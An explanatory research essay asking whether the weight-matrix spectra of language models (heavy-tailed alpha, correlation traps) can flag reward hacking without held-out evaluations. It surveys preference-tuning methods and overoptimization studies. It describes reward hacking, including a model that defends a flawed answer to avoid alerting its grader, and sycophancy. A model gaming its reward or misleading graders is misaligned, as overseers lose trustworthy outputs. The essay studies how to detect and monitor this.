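# Can the spectra of weight matrices reveal reward hacking without held-out evaluations?

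## Reward hacking, preference tuning and the spectrum of a weight matrix

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a model's training score without improving the outcome the score is meant to track. In large language models it appears late in training, when developers switch from having the model imitate text to rewarding its answers. Developers usually try to catch it with held-out evaluations, which test the model's behaviour on prompts or judgments that played no part in training. Other researchers, drawing on random matrix theory, hold that one can judge a trained network's quality from its weights alone, by computing the singular values of its weight matrices. If this worked for language models trained with reinforcement learning, developers could monitor for reward hacking without testing the model on any prompts.

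### How preference tuning works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible answer. Preference tuning adjusts those probabilities using comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating good examples. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer with a single number. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, which says that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher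 than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance.

Then comes the policy update ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). The model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity to maximize is the average of

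r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the starting model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it learned from.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this update. It compares each reward with a baseline, the reward predicted by a separate network called the critic, and limits how much any one step can change the probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the critic. The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and GRPO computes the baseline from their scores.

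Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best possible policy for the objective above has a known form: π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains, for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, is the loss

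−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training becomes a classification exercise on a fixed set of comparisons, and the policy need not write anything while it learns. A reward is still present, but only implicitly, in the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the policy update and the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a program. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which named the method, the program gave ten points for a correct answer and zero otherwise, on roughly 30,000 prompts covering school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. Such a checker doesn't reward flattery or length, but it is narrow. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that rewarding only the final answer gives a sound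 derivation and a lucky guess the same score.

### Four failures that are easy to confuse

Each of these methods has a proxy reward, the score used in training, and a true reward, the outcome that score is meant to represent. Reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the gap between them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gives a clear example. A model must link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticize its own chain. Another model grades the whole response. To get from "deep" to "nowhere", a model that hacks the reward uses "nowhere in" as a link and defends it as valid, because admitting the flaw would alert the grader.

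Researchers disagree about how bad the result must be to count as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition and asked when a proxy is unhackable, meaning that raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the set of all possible randomized policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically any useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, so the remaining question is whether a given training run has hacked it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a run as hacking only if the optimized policy ends with a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Suppose a model satisfies 50 per cent of users before tuning, 60 per cent midway and 55 per cent at the end. This run does not count as hacking under that definition,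 because satisfaction ended higher than it started. Under the broader definition used here, behaviour in the second half that kept raising the proxy while satisfaction fell does count. A detector's measured performance can therefore depend on which definition was used to assign the labels.

Overoptimization is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises but true quality declines. In the example just given, it is the drop from 60 to 55. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may earn high proxy scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect the quality people wanted. Reward hacking can occur before overoptimization begins, as when a model hacks its reward on one prompt in twenty while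 the average quality of its answers is still improving.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the rate at which a model endorses a user's false stance, excluding mistakes the model would make anyway. For example, a model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user who writes that 17 × 6 is 112, but answers 102 when asked plainly. Preference tuning increases sycophancy when, across the starting model's own answers, agreement correlates positively with the exponential of the reward. If the starting model almost never agrees with the error, training has little to amplify. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking when the reward favours agreement over truth, which can happen when human raters do.

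Capability loss is a decline in what the model can do. For example, a model has lost capability if it used to answer 102 when asked for 17 × 6 and now gets it wrong without pressure from a user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, and calls this an "alignment tax". This can happen without an exploit. During RLVR, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* made a real gain on school mathematics test problems, from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while its average on six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

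### The curve that rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure overoptimization carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a language model against a proxy while recording both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

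With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under PPO followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β). In terms of KL divergence, then, the point of no gain lies about 7.4 times as far out as the peak. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. There the formula was d(α − βd), and a version fitted on n up to 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons softened the decline. Raising the KL penalty only stopped the run earlier on the same curve.

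The gold model is also a neural network, so the experiment shows one network diverging from another. Lambert describes a similar result with human data. Anthropic researchers split a set of human comparisons in two, trained a reward model on each half and optimized against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

DPO also over-optimizes, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell with all three methods, and most of the loosely constrained runs peaked after a quarter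 of a pass through the data. IPO held up best, with little or no decline at the largest size. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with ordinary DPO settings was losing to its starting model by the second pass.

The decline is common but does not occur in every run. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO-based RLHF on the same dialogue data. DPO's win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell, while the GRPO run's reward and win rate rose together throughout the observed period. A monitor that flagged every large gain in reward would have raised a false alarm on the GRPO run.

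How far a policy can safely be optimized against a proxy reward seems to depend on how much preference data was used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their formula closely fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also implies steeply diminishing returns from more data, since a hundred times as many comparisons extends the useful KL budget by only about 4.6 units.

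### Why anyone would want to avoid held-out evaluations

Finding the peak of the curve is expensive because it requires measuring true quality at many checkpoints, and each measurement needs fresh answers and a person or trusted model to judge them. The metrics that training produces for free are not good substitutes. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it is only loosely tied to the quality of what the model writes. He and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept improving after the win rate had started to fall, so even an evaluation on held-out data can miss the decline if it doesn't measure the quality of the model's answers.

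The coverage of evaluations is a harder problem than their cost, because an evaluation finds only what its designers thought to test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, and the company released the update.

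Tests also become less reliable over time. Questions leak into training data (contamination), so a high score may reflect memorization, and developers can tune models for the test. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 9* that Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, with a special chatty variant of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

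A data-free metric, which is computed from the weights alone, would need no prompts or judges and would have no test questions to leak. Someone could still game it by training against it. The larger doubt is whether the weights contain information about reward hacking in a form that such a metric can detect.

### A weight matrix and its singular values

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix W with first row (3, 0) and second row (4, 5) turns (1, 0) into (3, 4) and (0, 1) into (0, 5). Both of these outputs have length 5. Across all inputs of length 1, the longest output has length 6.71, from the input (0.71, 0.71), and the shortest has length 2.24, from (0.71, −0.71).

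These two numbers are the singular values of W. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a stretching factor:

W = 6.71 · u₁v₁ᵀ + 2.24 · u₂v₂ᵀ

Here v₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and v₂ = (0.71, −0.71) are the input directions, and u₁ = (0.32, 0.95) and u₂ = (0.95, −0.32) are the output directions. Many papers use the squares of the singular values, 45 and 5, which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, whereas the eigenvalues of W itself are 3 and 5. "Spectrum" can mean either the singular values or their squares.

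Two summaries of the spectrum are common. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71, and is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one, here (45 + 5)/45 = 1.11. It measures how many directions account for most of the matrix's effect. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates, while two equal singular values would give 2.

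The singular values don't include the directions. Swapping the two rows of W leaves the spectrum unchanged, but (1, 0) now maps to (4, 3) instead of (3, 4).

Now suppose training raises the 5 in the corner to 5.5. The weight change, ΔW, is the tuned matrix minus the original, so it has 0.5 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. Its spectral norm is 0.5 and its stable rank is 1. The tuned matrix has singular values of 7.06 and 2.34, but someone who has only the tuned matrix cannot tell how much training changed either value.

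### The spectrum of pure noise

To say that a spectrum looks unusual, one needs to know what an uninformative matrix looks like. Training normally starts from random weights, and the Marchenko–Pastur law describes their spectrum. Let a matrix have N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance s². As the matrix grows with M/N fixed, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N fill the interval from s²(1 − √(M/N))² to s²(1 + √(M/N))², with a density at each point λ of

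√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2π s² (M/N) λ)

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends. The sharp upper edge is the useful part. A matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 random entries with standard deviation 0.02 should have singular values between 0.64 and 1.92, give or take a little. A singular value of 3 would be next to impossible by chance, so it points to structure.

Structure in a weight matrix does not always produce an eigenvalue beyond the noise edge. If we add a single pattern, one input direction tied to one output direction, to the same noise matrix, the top of the spectrum stays at the noise edge unless the pattern's own singular value exceeds about 0.9. An eigenvalue beyond the edge also does not show what the structure is for. Pre-training has already pushed the spectrum well away from the noise law by the time preference tuning begins. Some researchers summarize that departure with a tail exponent,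 the exponent of a power law fitted to the largest eigenvalues.

### What the examiner has to work with

Claims about reading a model from its weights often differ in how much else they assume. Four levels of access cover the cases.

| Access | What the examiner holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | The tuned matrices | Spectrum, spectral norm, stable rank, comparison with the noise law |
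| Weights plus starting model | The same matrices before and after tuning | All of that, plus the size, spectrum and directions of ΔW |
| Weights plus labelled models | Other tuned models, each already known to be hacked or clean | A threshold or classifier for any of these numbers |
| Running the model | The model and some inputs | Internal activations, answers, KL divergence |

Only analysing the final weights by themselves or comparing them with the starting model avoids evaluation entirely. Using a set of labelled models requires held-out evaluations of those models to produce the labels. This still saves evaluations if one calibration serves many later runs, but not if every new model family or reward needs its own. Methods that run the model are a separate category, even when nobody grades the answers. KL divergence, the obvious alternative monitor, falls into this category because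 estimating it requires running the model on prompts.

Developers monitoring their own training runs always have the starting weights, so the restriction to final weights matters mainly to outsiders, who may download a finished model whose developers never published its earlier checkpoints.

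## The case for judging a layer by the eigenvalues of its weights

Charles Martin, who wrote the open-source program WeightWatcher, and Michael Mahoney, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that one can grade each layer of a trained network from its weights alone. Their theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization (HTSR), does not compare the final weights with those of the starting model.

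### Heavy tails as a record of learning

Training pulls a layer's spectrum away from the Marchenko–Pastur law because many weights come to encode the same patterns in the data and so vary together. One strong pattern pushes one eigenvalue past the noise edge. As patterns of many different strengths build up, the top of the spectrum stretches into a long tail, and in well-trained networks the density of eigenvalues there falls roughly as a power law:

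ρ(λ) ∝ λ^−α

A lower alpha means a heavier tail. Doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 4 when alpha is 2, and by 16 when alpha is 4.

The central claim, stated in *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025), is that the parts of a layer that help the network on new data gather in the directions with the largest eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue distribution of a better-trained layer has a tail that decays more slowly. Engineers normally add regularization to stop a network from fitting noise. The term "self-regularization" in the theory's name reflects the view that ordinary training does this by itself.

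A heavy-tailed spectrum can also arise without any learning. A matrix of independent numbers drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution will have large eigenvalues because a few of its entries are enormous. Martin and Hinrichs find that trained layers usually have no such entries, and that their tails come from correlations between the weights. The eigenvalues alone don't show which cause produced a tail, so WeightWatcher has a separate test to tell them apart.

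### How WeightWatcher fits alpha

For a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, WeightWatcher forms the correlation matrix X = WᵀW/N and computes its M eigenvalues. It must then decide where the tail starts, since the power law is supposed to describe only the largest eigenvalues. Given a cutoff λ_min with n eigenvalues at or above it, the assumed density is

p(λ) = ((α − 1)/λ_min) · (λ/λ_min)^−α

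The log-likelihood of the n eigenvalues is n ln(α − 1) − α Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min), plus a term that doesn't involve alpha. Setting its derivative to zero gives

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i/λ_min)

The program repeats this for each candidate cutoff and keeps the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution and the observed one. If even the smallest distance is large, the layer's eigenvalues do not follow a power law and its alpha means little.

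Suppose the eigenvalues are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3, and the cutoff is 1. Their logarithms add up to 2.38, so alpha is 1 + 5/2.38 = 3.10. A cutoff of 1.5 would leave three eigenvalues and give an alpha of 4.06. But the distance would rise from 0.20 to 0.33, so the program would select the cutoff of 1.

Now suppose further training raises the largest eigenvalue from 3 to 6 and leaves the others unchanged. The logarithms add up to 3.07 and alpha falls to 2.63, a better score. The calculation doesn't depend on what the strengthened direction does, so alpha would be 2.63 whether that direction carried a rule of grammar or a habit of flattering the user.

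### The range from 2 to 6, weighted alpha and correlation traps

According to HTSR, a layer with an alpha above about 6 is close to random and has learned little. A layer between 2 and 6 is healthy, and the closer to 2 the better. A layer below 2 has overfitted. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80 to 90 per cent of layers in large, well-trained networks fall between 2 and 6, and that values below 2 are rare in the best networks.

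The number 2 has a mathematical basis. The average eigenvalue of X equals the average squared weight, and a pure power law with alpha of 2 or less has no finite average. The eigenvalues of a real matrix always have a finite average, but when alpha is below 2, a few of the largest dominate it.

Alpha ignores the overall size of the weights. Doubling every weight multiplies every eigenvalue by four and leaves their ratios unchanged. Weighted alpha, which Martin and Mahoney call AlphaHat, brings size back in. It multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest eigenvalue and averages over the L layers:

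(1/L) Σ α_l · log₁₀ λ_max,l

In the example above, weighted alpha rises from 1.48 to 2.04 while alpha falls. Published results conflict on whether that is good or bad. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that the more accurate networks had lower weighted alpha on one of two tasks. Martin and Hinrichs derive a measure of layer quality that rises with weighted alpha. They attribute the opposite trend in earlier work to a different normalization of the matrices, but say they have not rigorously checked this.

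The separate test for oversized entries looks for correlation traps. WeightWatcher randomly shuffles a matrix's entries, which destroys any correlations among them, and compares the shuffled spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. An eigenvalue that still lies well beyond the noise edge is a trap, and it must come from a few huge weights or from a shift in the average weight.

A small shift is enough. Take the earlier noise matrix of 4,096 by 1,024 entries with standard deviation 0.02, whose largest singular value should be about 1.92. If every entry rises by 0.001, a twentieth of the standard deviation, the shift alone contributes a singular value of 0.001 × √(4,096 × 1,024) = 2.05, and shuffling the entries does not remove it. Martin and Hinrichs accept that such a shift may be harmless and do not claim that every trap harms a network.

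### What SETOL adds

HTSR began as a set of observed regularities. SETOL, short for Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning, is an attempt to derive them. It borrows a model from the statistical physics of learning in which a "student" network imitates a "teacher". Martin and Hinrichs take the trained layer as the teacher and consider all student matrices whose spectra have the same form. They then average how closely student and teacher overlap. A larger average means higher layer quality Q, the layer's contribution to accuracy on new data. For very wide layers the average reduces to a sum over the tail eigenvalues:

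Q² = Σ G(λ_i), where G(λ) = ∫ R(z) dz from λ_min to λ

R is the R-transform, a function that random matrix theory assigns to each spectrum. If the derivation holds, a layer's quality depends only on its eigenvalues.

The derivation requires the tail's eigenvalues to multiply to 1 after suitable scaling, as 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 do. This condition gives a second way to place the cutoff, without using a power law. Martin and Hinrichs find that the two cutoffs nearly coincide when alpha is close to 2, both in a small network and in many layers of large pretrained ones. This agreement is the best new reason to think that 2 is a special value rather than a convenient round number.

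The last step, from the formula to alpha, is much less rigorous. Martin and Hinrichs choose a constant R, keep only the largest eigenvalue, and suppose, "for illustrative purposes", that its logarithm varies as 1/α. That relation often fails in real networks. In the contest study, Martin and Mahoney compared average alpha with the average logarithm of the largest eigenvalue across groups of networks. R², the share of variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, ranged from 0.80 to 0.11 across the groups. SETOL therefore makes it plausible that some function of the tail measures quality, but it doesn't show that alpha is that function.

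Martin and Hinrichs also tested a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. In one experiment, they replaced each weight matrix with the part built from its tail eigenvalues alone. As training error approached its minimum, the reduced network's accuracy generally got closer to the full network's, which supports the claim that the tail carries what the network has learned.

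Another experiment raised the learning rate in steps, up to 32 times the default, with five random starts at each setting. Test error fell as the first layer's alpha fell towards 2, but at the highest rate alpha dropped below 2 and test error jumped. Reducing the batch size to a single example had the same effect. But training error jumped as well, so the problem was visible in the ordinary training curve, whereas reward hacking is not.

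### Ranking finished networks

The early evidence for HTSR came from comparing networks that others had already trained. Martin and Mahoney started with image classifiers in 2019, and by 2021 they and Peng had covered hundreds of published vision and language models. Martin and Mahoney recount that weighted alpha predicted trends in the models' reported accuracy better than measures based on matrix norms, without using training or test data. In 2022, Yang, Theisen and colleagues studied language models in more detail using a similar approach.

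Collections of published models mix different depths, sizes and training recipes, so a number that only tracks depth can rank them well. A 2020 contest on predicting generalization made it possible to separate these influences. Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 of its image classifiers, which fall into ten groups. Networks in the same group have the same depth and differ mainly in settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay.

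In every group, lower alpha went with higher test accuracy, but pooling the groups for the second of the contest's two tasks reversed the trend. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose three shallow networks have alphas of 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 and accuracies of 84, 83 and 82 per cent, while three deep ones have alphas of 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 and accuracies of 92, 91 and 90 per cent. Lower alpha goes with higher accuracy at each depth, but across all six networks higher alpha goes with higher accuracy.

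The table gives averages over the groups for each task. A rank correlation compares only the order of two lists and runs from −1 to 1. A negative value here means lower scores went with higher accuracy.

| Metric | First task: R² | First task: rank correlation | Second task: R² | Second task: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
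| Log of largest eigenvalue | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Distance from the fitted power law | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

Martin and Mahoney address the paradox with weighted alpha, which removes the reversal in the pooled data. However, the second row shows that on the first task it is almost no help in telling which network in a group is better. In one group it tended to rank worse networks higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

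The paradox itself is not a serious objection for someone monitoring a single training run. The architecture never changes during a run, so the relevant comparisons are those within a group, where plain alpha does reasonably well. But its reliability varies a lot between groups, with an R² of 0.88 in the best and 0.09 in the worst.

The last row is awkward for the theory because, on the second task, the error of the power-law fit predicted accuracy better than the fitted exponent did. Martin and Hinrichs say this is often true of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If so, it is unclear whether the exponent is the right quantity to monitor.

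In several groups in the contest data, training accuracy was also something like a misleading proxy, since the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy. Among the deepest networks on the first task, this inverse relation had an R² of 0.78, while alpha still predicted test accuracy in the right direction, with an R² of 0.45. Choosing among them by training accuracy would have picked the worst networks, but choosing by alpha would have done better than chance. A developer would want this kind of help against reward hacking, although all of these networks were image classifiers and the failure was ordinary overfitting.

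### A collapse within a single run

Grokking happens when a network fits its training data perfectly long before it does well on new data. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) kept training such a network far beyond the point where most experiments stop. It had three layers and learned from 1,000 MNIST images without weight decay, the usual penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and fell to about 50 per cent by ten million, while training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this collapse anti-grokking.

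| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps (peak test accuracy) | 10 million steps (after the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 0 (1 in the 2025 paper) | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 0 (1 in the 2025 paper) | 1 |

This is the strongest evidence for HTSR as a monitor because, within a single run, true performance falls and the spectrum changes dramatically while the training score stays perfect. Prakash and Martin compared alpha with four other measures, including the overall size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons. None of the four clearly separated the collapse from the successful phase before it.

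The timing is less impressive. The 2025 paper describes a fall below 2 as an early warning. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, place the fall just after the drop in test accuracy, and they demote alpha to a secondary signal. The table shows why. Accuracy was highest when average alpha was 2.9, not 2. A developer who waited for the supposedly ideal value would have trained past the best checkpoint. (The first layer's 0.9 is also odd, since the formula above cannot return a value below 1. WeightWatcher may have fitted a variant such as a truncated power law.)

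Correlation traps are now the primary signal, and they appear as the collapse begins. Prakash and Martin connect them to memorization. After the collapse, the first layer's leading input direction looked like a handwritten 8, and a few of the layer's weights had become enormous, including one at −14.78. They also prove that a single large enough weight is enough to create a trap. This suggests monitoring the largest absolute weight in each layer, which takes much less computation, but they did not include that measure in their comparison.

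Traps also appeared in a run with a small amount of weight decay, which did not collapse. Its test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then held steady. At ten million steps, this network had two traps in its first layer and one in its second. The collapsed network had an average of 7.5 in its first layer and also one in its second. The more damaged network had more traps, but treating any trap as a sign of failure would have flagged a network that still worked well.

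A second experiment makes alpha harder to interpret. Prakash and Martin trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. It too learned the task and later collapsed, and the number of traps again grew. This time, however, alpha moved in the opposite direction, rising from near 2 at peak accuracy to 3.14 in one typical layer, well inside the healthy range. The spectra looked overfitted at every stage, even when the network had mastered the task. Prakash and Martin conclude that such cases also require inspecting the spectra by eye, which would be hard to do for every matrix of a large language model at every checkpoint.

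Both experiments are very different from preference tuning. The MNIST run began with weights eight times their usual size and made two million passes over its data, while most of the loosely constrained DPO runs described earlier peaked after a quarter of one pass. The failures also differ, since anti-grokking is overfitting rather than overoptimization. A language model that is hacking its reward therefore need not contain the memorized templates that revealed the failure in the MNIST network.

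Researchers have estimated power-law exponents for the layers of large language models, but have no outcomes to compare them with. Prakash and Martin found an unusual number of layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and suggest that this may hurt the models in unpredictable ways. Martin and Hinrichs found that every layer of Falcon-40B had an exponent between 2 and 6, whereas Llama-65B had many layers above 6 and a few below 2. They infer that Llama's training was suboptimal. Testing these diagnoses would require showing that the flagged models behave worse than expected for their size and training data.

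### Using alpha to steer training

*AlphaDecay* (2025) uses the metric differently, to set weight decay during language-model training. It computes alpha for each module and applies stronger decay to modules with higher alpha, updating the assignment every 500 steps. In tests on a Llama-style model with 135 million parameters, this gave consistently lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than uniform weight decay, across several overall decay strengths.

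The result is useful because it comes from pre-training a language model and because the spectrum is measured during training. It indicates that differences in alpha between modules contain information an optimizer can use. It does not test detection, because balancing the modules could improve a model even if alpha did not show when that model had started to get worse.

Martin and Hinrichs advise against adding alpha to the training objective, because the easiest way to get a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make a few individual weights very large. Alpha is therefore a proxy that training could hack, improving the score without improving the learning it stands for.

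### Whether there is a power law to fit

Critics have looked for power laws in weight spectra without finding them. Martin and Hinrichs reply that such failures are likely when researchers don't estimate alpha and the cutoff together. Their methodological point is fair, but they also acknowledge that nobody knows what spectrum a trained weight matrix should have in theory, and that two quite different cutoffs can fit a layer almost equally well.

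The limited size of weight matrices makes it hard to tell whether their spectra follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney quote a rule of thumb that a power law is meaningful only if it holds over at least two to three factors of ten. If alpha is 3, the chance that a tail eigenvalue exceeds 100 times the cutoff is 100^−2, or one in 10,000. It would take about 10,000 tail eigenvalues to expect one that large, and a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix has only 1,024 eigenvalues. If alpha is 2, about 100 tail eigenvalues would be enough. Over most of the healthy range of alpha, then, a weight matrix is too small to pass the test even if its spectrum does follow a power law.

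Part of HTSR can still hold if the tail is not a power law. Rearranging the formula shows that 1/(α − 1) is the average of ln(λ_i/λ_min) over the tail. This average is a reasonable summary of how spread out the large eigenvalues are, whatever distribution they come from, so it could still track quality. But α = 2 would lose its special status, because the argument from diverging averages applies only to real power laws.

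The choice of cutoff also adds error to alpha. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (Loftus, 2026) estimated alpha for a typical trained network using cutoffs from the top 30 per cent to the top 5 per cent of its eigenvalues. The results ranged from 1.47 to 1.87, a spread of about 25 per cent.

The shape of a matrix also affects its fitted alpha. Martin and Hinrichs generated random matrices with known heavy tails and found that the fitted alpha depended strongly on the ratio of rows to columns across the range from 2 to 6. Two layers with equally heavy tails can therefore get different scores because one is square and the other is long and thin. This affects comparisons between layers, including any method that ranks modules by alpha, and the use of fixed thresholds such as 2 and 6. It matters less for comparing checkpoints, because a matrix keeps its shape throughout training.

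### Bad labels and ordinary training settings

Loftus ran the clearest independent test of what affects alpha. In the first part, Loftus trained small networks on MNIST digits after replacing a fraction of the correct labels with random ones, using 21 noise levels, from none to all, with three runs at each. Alpha in the middle hidden layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984 for noise levels left out of the fit. The best measure based on the size of the weights had an R² of 0.149. A detector calibrated on artificial noise also estimated the rate of human labelling errors in a set of photographs to within three percentage points.

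In the second part, Loftus used only correct labels and varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay over 180 combinations. Alpha's R² dropped to 0.167, slightly below the 0.219 for the overall size of the weights. This result counts less against alpha because test accuracy ranged only from 91.1 to 98.6 per cent, which left little variation to predict. The R² also pools networks of different depths, and the contest data showed that pooling can hide a relationship that holds at each depth.

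More troubling for a monitor, alpha was higher in networks that had memorized random labels than in networks that had learned real ones. In the first layer of the MNIST network, it was 3.5 with random labels and 2.1 with real ones. Test accuracy with random labels was 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing, yet 3.5 is a healthy score on the HTSR scale. Loftus measured the tail with a fixed cutoff, so the numbers do not correspond exactly to WeightWatcher's. Still, alpha rose with memorization here and with the collapse in modular addition, but fell in the MNIST collapse, so an alarm set for only one direction would miss some failures.

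Loftus attributes the high alpha to a lack of shared structure. Each random label has to be stored separately, which spreads the changes over many directions, whereas a real pattern concentrates them in a few. If this is right, many exploits would resemble good learning. "Agree with the user" is a simple rule that applies to thousands of prompts, so a network could presumably store it as compactly as any useful skill.

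### From finished models to checkpoints

Even if every measurement were exact, a metric that ranked finished models correctly might not rank the checkpoints of one run correctly. Alpha tends to fall as training proceeds. In the MNIST run it fell from 4.0 to 2.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy rose and then fell. A number that moves steadily in one direction cannot identify a peak unless someone knows in advance which value corresponds to it. HTSR gives that value as 2, but average alpha was 2.9 at the peak of the MNIST run, and in modular addition alpha moved away from 2 during the collapse, on the side that should be safe.

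Checkpoints also differ from each other much less than models do. The contest networks came from separate runs with different settings, whereas two neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their weights, and preference tuning may barely change alpha. Sharing weights cancels some of the measurement error, but not the error that arises when the cutoff jumps between checkpoints. In the worked example, moving the cutoff from 1 to 1.5 changed alpha by almost a full point with no change in the weights.

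The favourable studies measured how well a network performs on new examples of the task it was trained on, or how well it predicts text. None of them compared a proxy reward with the outcome it stands for. The developers of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, have used WeightWatcher during preference tuning, so the tool is at least practical in that setting.

Alpha computed from the final weights reflects the combined effect of pre-training and preference tuning. A small, harmful change to weights whose eigenvalues already have a well-formed tail could leave alpha almost unchanged.

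## The case for examining the change in the weights instead

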